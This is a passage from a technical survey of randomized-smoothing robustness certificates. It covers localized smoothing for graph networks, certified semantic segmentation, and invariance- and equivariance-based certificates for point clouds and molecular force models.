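Localized smoothing did better on graphs. The main model was APPNP, which makes a prediction for each node and then combines predictions from the entire graph, giving more weight to closely connected nodes. Schuchardt and colleagues divided Citeseer into five clusters. When labelling a node, they deleted few attributes in the clusters with the most links to the node's own cluster and more elsewhere. The baseline was sparsity-aware smoothing with the same deletion probability everywhere, and both methods used 500,000 samples in total.

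For attacks that delete attributes, the average certifiable radius was up to three times as large as the baseline's. Some localized models were also about seven percentage points more accurate than any baseline. The researchers suggest that deleting distant attributes acts as a kind of regularization, which makes a model less sensitive to irrelevant detail. They evaluated the certificates on validation nodes, and each split has only 20 of these per class, or 120 across the six classes, so seven percentage points is about eight nodes.

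Part of the gain in robustness comes from the new base certificate, variance-constrained certification, which beat the older certificate for sparsity-aware smoothing even when both used isotropic noise. Localization probably accounts for the difference in accuracy, which stayed at about seven points when Schuchardt and colleagues gave the baseline the new base certificate. In a comparison of individual models, the linear program also considerably raised certified accuracy for attacks with five or more deletions.

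The results were weaker in other settings. On Cora-ML, localized smoothing increased the average certifiable radius for deletions by at least 50%, but accuracy fell by 8.6%. Another setting increased the radius by 20% and lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. With a six-layer graph convolutional network (GCN) on Citeseer, localized smoothing was better for deletions, but some isotropic models were more robust to additions. The certificates for additions were also much weaker on Cora-ML.

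The problem with additions comes largely from the new base certificate. The noise adds each absent attribute with a probability of only 1%, because a higher probability would fill the sparse data with random words. If the noise also deletes 60% of the existing attributes, an attribute that the attacker adds has a weight of about 2.8, compared with 0.49 for one that the attacker deletes. For the GCN, the base certificates for additions had average radii at least 50% smaller than the best isotropic result, and the linear program could not compensate for this.

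In their ethics statement, Schuchardt and colleagues warn that more robust models also make harmful uses such as mass surveillance harder to resist.

### Later work on targeted noise and segmentation

Later methods target the noise in different ways. In *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023), Scholten and colleagues from Günnemann's group add noise only to a random subset of an object's parts, such as some of an image's pixels or a graph's nodes. They report better trade-offs between robustness and accuracy for both image and node classification.

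Hong and colleagues train neural networks to choose the noise strength for each input value. They report up to 182.6% higher certified accuracy at large radii for image classifiers that give one label per image. Their guarantee has the same form as the inequality above, so learned noise could in principle replace the hand-chosen grid distances, which might help when distance is a poor guide to what the model uses. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) varies the noise from one input to another, which is valid as long as the noise level stays constant within the certified region. The noise is still isotropic for any single input, so it gives no information about locality.

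SegCertify is still the usual starting point for certified segmentation. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies SegCertify's pixel-by-pixel scheme to explanations of a model's decisions. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, avoid sampling by building networks with a known Lipschitz constant *L*, so the scores for the whole image can change by at most *L* times the length of the perturbation.

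This also gives a collective certificate, because the attacker has to divide the total movement of the scores among the pixels. Changing a set of labels requires a perturbation whose squared length is at least the sum of the squared radii of those pixels. Suppose 100 pixels each have a certified radius of 0.05 and the budget is 0.1. The naïve count of robust pixels is 0, but the attacker can change at most four labels, because 4 × 0.05² = 0.1², so at least 96 pixels keep theirs. Unlike localized smoothing, this argument doesn't require the model to be local.

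On Cityscapes, Massena and colleagues certified 81.8% of pixels as correct at a budget of 0.1, compared with 83.1% for SegCertify. Their method took about 0.1 seconds per image, and SegCertify took about a minute. At a budget of 0.17, their method certified 77.3% and SegCertify 84.8%. They left localized smoothing out of the comparison because 1,204 seconds per image is far too slow for their intended real-time uses. Their bound is pessimistic because it allows every change in the scores up to the limit, including changes that no perturbation of the image could cause. They suggest using information about receptive fields to rule some of these out.

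## Certificates that use a model's invariances

The 2022 certificates by Schuchardt and Günnemann cover one prediction at a time, so they are not collective. Like the collective certificates, they add one known fact about the model to ordinary randomized smoothing, a black-box method that uses only the votes under noise. The collective certificates use the model's locality, while the 2022 certificates use its invariance to transformations such as rotation. Schuchardt and Günnemann call this a gray-box approach. The extra fact rules out some of the worst-case classifiers that limit ordinary smoothing, so the same votes can support a stronger guarantee.

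A model is invariant under a transformation if applying the transformation to an input never changes the prediction. The main examples here are classifiers for point clouds, which are lists of points that a laser scanner or depth camera measures on an object's surface. A chair is still a chair after it is moved or turned, and reordering the points doesn't change the object either. The orbit of a point cloud is the set of all clouds that the permitted transformations can produce from it. For shifts, this means the same object at every possible position, and for rotations, at every possible angle. An invariant model gives every cloud in an orbit the same label.

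### Undoing the harmless part of a change

The guarantee applies to the smoothed model, so smoothing must preserve the invariance. Isotropic Gaussian noise does this because its distribution is the same in every direction. Rotating a point cloud and then adding noise gives the same distribution of noisy copies as adding noise and then rotating. The base model gives each noisy copy the same label before and after the rotation, so the vote shares don't change. The same argument works for shifts, reflections and reordering of the points. Noise that was stronger along one axis would break the symmetry under rotation.

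Now suppose ordinary smoothing guarantees the label for every input within distance *R* of *x*. If a transformation can move a perturbed input *x*′ into this ball, the label of *x*′ must be the same too, since the transformation doesn't affect the prediction. The orbit-based certificate therefore covers every *x*′ with

$$\min_{g \in G} \|g \cdot x' - x\| < R,$$

where *G* is the set of permitted transformations and *g*·*x*′ is the result of applying *g* to *x*′.

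Suppose a model takes two points on a line as input, and its prediction doesn't change when both points shift by the same amount. Smoothing certifies the prediction within a radius of 0.5. An attacker moves one point by 3.0 and the other by 3.2. This change has a length of √(3.0² + 3.2²), or about 4.4, so ordinary smoothing doesn't certify the prediction against it. But the average shift is 3.1, and moving both points back by that amount leaves changes of −0.1 and 0.1, with a length of about 0.14. This is less than 0.5, so the prediction is certified. If we plot the positions of the points as coordinates, the invariance extends the certified region from a disc of radius 0.5 to an infinitely long strip.

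The strip is only as wide as the disc. If an attacker moves the two points by equal amounts in opposite directions, there is no average shift for the certificate to remove, so the guarantee still ends at a length of 0.5. The orbit-based certificate adds protection against changes that consist mostly of a shift or rotation, but the largest ball it guarantees has the same radius.

The best transformation is easy to find for shifts, by subtracting the average, and for rotations, by using a standard matrix decomposition. Finding the best combination of reordering and rotation is harder because the best matching of points depends on the angle. An approximate search still can't produce a false certificate, because any transformation that moves *x*′ into the ball proves that the label is unchanged.

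### The worst invariant classifier

The orbit-based certificate uses invariance only after smoothing has produced its ball. That ball allows for every classifier with the observed vote share *q*, including classifiers that are not invariant. Schuchardt and Günnemann's tight certificate restricts the search from the start. It considers all classifiers *h* that have the invariance and give the label *y* with probability at least *q* under noise around *x*, and finds the lowest probability of *y* that any of them can have under noise around *x*′:

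$$\min_{h\ \text{invariant}} \Pr_{z \sim \mathcal N(x',\sigma^2 I)}[h(z)=y] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{z \sim \mathcal N(x,\sigma^2 I)}[h(z)=y] \ge q.$$

If the result exceeds one half, *y* remains the majority label at *x*′. No method can prove more from *q* and the invariance alone.

For shifts, the tight certificate is the same as the orbit-based one. The worst classifier for ordinary smoothing has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. Once we subtract the average shift from that change, a flat boundary perpendicular to the remainder is unaffected by shifts. The worst classifier is therefore already invariant, so excluding non-invariant classifiers doesn't strengthen the certificate. For rotations, the tight certificate is strictly stronger, because rotating a flat boundary generally changes it.

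A rotation-invariant classifier must give every input in an orbit the same label, so the worst such classifier is found by assigning labels to whole orbits. Orbits are ranked by the ratio of two likelihoods, that of reaching the orbit by adding noise to *x*′ divided by that of reaching it by adding noise to *x*. The worst classifier assigns *y* to the orbits with the lowest ratios, which add the least probability at *x*′ relative to what they add at *x*, until their total probability around *x* reaches the required share *q*.

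In two dimensions the ratio has a simple form. Let *s*ₓ(*z*) be the largest inner product between a noisy cloud *z* and any rotation of *x*, which measures how well the two match at the best angle. Averaging the Gaussian density over all angles gives, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{I_0\big(s_{x'}(z)/\sigma^2\big)}{I_0\big(s_x(z)/\sigma^2\big)},$$

where *I*₀ is a standard function, the modified Bessel function of order zero. One can then evaluate the certificate by Monte Carlo sampling. Draw many noisy copies of *x*, compute the ratio for each, and find the threshold below which a share *q* of them falls. Then draw noisy copies of *x*′ and count how many fall below the same threshold. This step never runs the neural network, which is needed only to estimate *q*. It doesn't even require full clouds, since the ratio depends on just four inner products, and one can sample those directly.

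The result depends on the size of the point cloud, the size of the change, and the direction of the change relative to the cloud, so it is not a single radius. Invariance under reordering is much harder to handle this way, because it would require averaging over every possible order of the points, and even 20 points have more than 10¹⁸ orders.

### When the tight certificate helps

Schuchardt and Günnemann found the clearest gain for inputs that are very small compared with the noise. In one example, an attacker enlarges an input of norm 0.01, with σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 0.8. Ordinary smoothing certifies changes up to about 0.4, and the tight certificate extends this to 0.73. The orbit-based certificate doesn't help here because no rotation can undo a change of scale.

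An example with a single point near the origin of a plane shows why invariance gives a stronger certificate. Without invariance, the worst classifier has a straight boundary 0.42 away from the point, and moving the point that far lowers the vote to one half. A rotation-invariant classifier can't have such a boundary, since its label may depend only on the distance from the origin. The worst one has a circular boundary of radius 0.90, which contains 80% of the noisy copies. The attacker has to move the point by 0.73 before half of the copies fall outside.

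Real point clouds are usually much larger than the noise. Schuchardt and Günnemann tested rotations on clouds made from MNIST's handwritten digits and on ModelNet40, a set of computer-designed objects in 40 classes. Ordinary smoothing failed at rotations of about 2°, while both new certificates still held. The tight certificate did not succeed on any sample where the orbit-based one failed.

Even a small rotation can exceed the radius certified by the ordinary guarantee, because the norm adds up the movements of all the points. For example, a cloud of 1,024 points at a typical distance of 0.6 from the centre has a norm of about 19, and rotating it by 2° produces a change of norm 0.67. With σ = 0.2, the certified radius is only about 0.66, even if all of ten thousand votes agree.

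The same difference in size explains why the tight certificate added nothing. Rotating a large cloud moves it along a large circle in the space of inputs, and the noise reaches only a short piece of that circle. That piece is nearly straight, so at this scale a rotation is almost a shift, and for shifts the two certificates give the same result. Schuchardt and Günnemann conclude that the orbit-based certificate is a good approximation in practice. It also takes far less computation, since it adds only one alignment to ordinary smoothing.

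Both certificates require exact invariance. A network trained on many rotated examples may still respond differently to some rotations, in which case the proof doesn't apply. A certificate also doesn't show that the invariance is appropriate. A model invariant to all rotations can't distinguish a 6 from a 9, even though its predictions for both digits can be provably stable.

### Outputs that should change with the input

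Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, start from the task instead of the model. They point out that the 2022 paper didn't discuss whether a constant prediction is desirable. In many tasks it isn't. A point cloud segmentation model labels every point, for example as part of a wing or an engine, so reordering the points should reorder the labels. Similarly, rotating a molecule should rotate the predicted forces on its atoms. Such tasks are equivariant, which means that when the input is transformed, the output should transform correspondingly. Invariance is the special case in which the output stays the same.

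In their definition, the attacker makes a small change to *x* and then applies any transformation *g* from the task's symmetries. To judge the result, we undo *g* on the output and compare it with the original prediction. The prediction *f*(*x*) is robust if

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ \max_{g\in G}\ d_{\text{out}}\big(f(x),\ g^{-1}\cdot f(g\cdot x')\big) \le \delta.$$

Here d_out measures the difference between two outputs, and δ is the largest acceptable difference. A model fails this test if its output stays constant when it should rotate with the input.

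The distance between two inputs is now their distance after the best alignment, as in the orbit-based certificate. Schuchardt and colleagues prove that this definition follows from three requirements: the distance must be the same for all symmetric versions of *x*′, never exceed the original distance, and otherwise be as large as possible.

If the model has the same symmetries as the task, an ordinary robustness proof is enough. *f*(*g*·*x*′) then equals *g*·*f*(*x*′), and undoing *g* leaves *f*(*x*′), which the ordinary proof already covers. Existing certificates therefore guarantee more than their original papers stated. For graphs, a proof against a limited number of added and deleted edges also covers any renumbering of the nodes. It is therefore a guarantee under graph edit distance, the smallest number of edge changes that make two graphs identical apart from the numbering. Computing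 that distance is NP-hard, but the proof doesn't require it.

This result also applies to collective certificates. If d_out is the number of labels that differ, and a collective certificate proves that at least 900 of 1,000 node labels stay the same under an attack, then δ is 100, and the bound still holds when the attacker also renumbers the nodes. But symmetry doesn't by itself make a collective certificate stronger than the naïve count. Aligning the input enlarges every label's ball in the same way, so the larger regions still contain the smaller ones, as in ordinary smoothing.

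The rule for combining votes, like the noise, must respect the symmetry. Majority voting works when the transformation leaves the labels unchanged or reorders them. For outputs that rotate, such as forces, Schuchardt and colleagues use center smoothing.

They applied this to molecular forces with DimeNet++, a network with the required symmetries, on eight molecules. The guaranteed limit on the change in the forces was, on average, 2 to 13 times smaller than the model's average test error. However, the perturbations were at most 2 femtometres, while a hydrogen atom has a radius of about 50,000 femtometres. Both the largest certifiable perturbation and the guaranteed limit grow roughly in proportion to the noise. If this pattern continued, the guaranteed limits would exceed the test errors at 100 times the noise.

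For node classification on Cora-ML, Schuchardt and colleagues assigned different costs to edge insertions and deletions. Raising the cost of insertions greatly increased the certified accuracy at a given budget, while the cost of deletions had almost no effect. This fits the earlier evidence that adding edges is a more dangerous attack than deleting them.

The approach requires that the task's symmetries are known in advance and that the model has them exactly. Schuchardt and colleagues note that this is common for graphs, point clouds and molecules, but less so for images. Vision transformers often perform better on images than equivariant networks do, and rotating an image by an arbitrary angle requires interpolating between pixels, which can break the symmetry.

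### The cost of exact invariance

Recent work on symmetry has mostly aimed for accuracy under attack or natural disturbances, without extending these proofs. Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, report that layers with rotation and scale symmetry make image classifiers more resistant to two standard attacks, without adversarial training. They also report better "certified" bounds, but these rely on CLEVER, which estimates how quickly the network's scores can change. The estimate can miss the worst case, so it doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that smoothing does.

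*Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui, 2026) identifies a problem that affects the 2022 certificates more directly. It compares ten point cloud networks on five datasets by measuring how far a disturbance moves a network's internal representation of an object. The representations of the three networks designed to be rotation-invariant moved least under rotation, but these networks were among the most sensitive to Gaussian noise on four of the five datasets. On ModelNet40, the drift under noise was 0.537 for the rotation-invariant RIConv++ and 0.105 for DGCNN, a standard network.

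Randomized smoothing adds this kind of noise, so sensitivity to it lowers *q* and shrinks the radius that the orbit-based certificate extends. An invariant model may therefore be better protected against rotations but less protected against other perturbations. Chowdhury and colleagues didn't compute certificates, so the size of this loss is unknown.

Canonicalization makes an ordinary network invariant by turning every input to a standard orientation before the network processes it. Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, and *CP$^2$* (2025) uses canonicalization to keep these sets reliable when objects appear at unfamiliar angles. But when Chowdhury and colleagues aligned objects by their main axes, they found the same sensitivity to noise as in the specially designed networks.

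Training reduces the problem. Chowdhury and colleagues retrained all ten networks to give similar representations to clean, rotated, noisy and partly hidden versions of an object. RIConv++ and the best standard network in that run then both averaged 82.3% accuracy on a separate set of corruptions. Smoothed models usually train on noisy inputs, so their loss from exact invariance may be smaller than the first comparison suggests. The standard networks still weren't exactly invariant after this training, so the orbit-based certificate can't be used with them.
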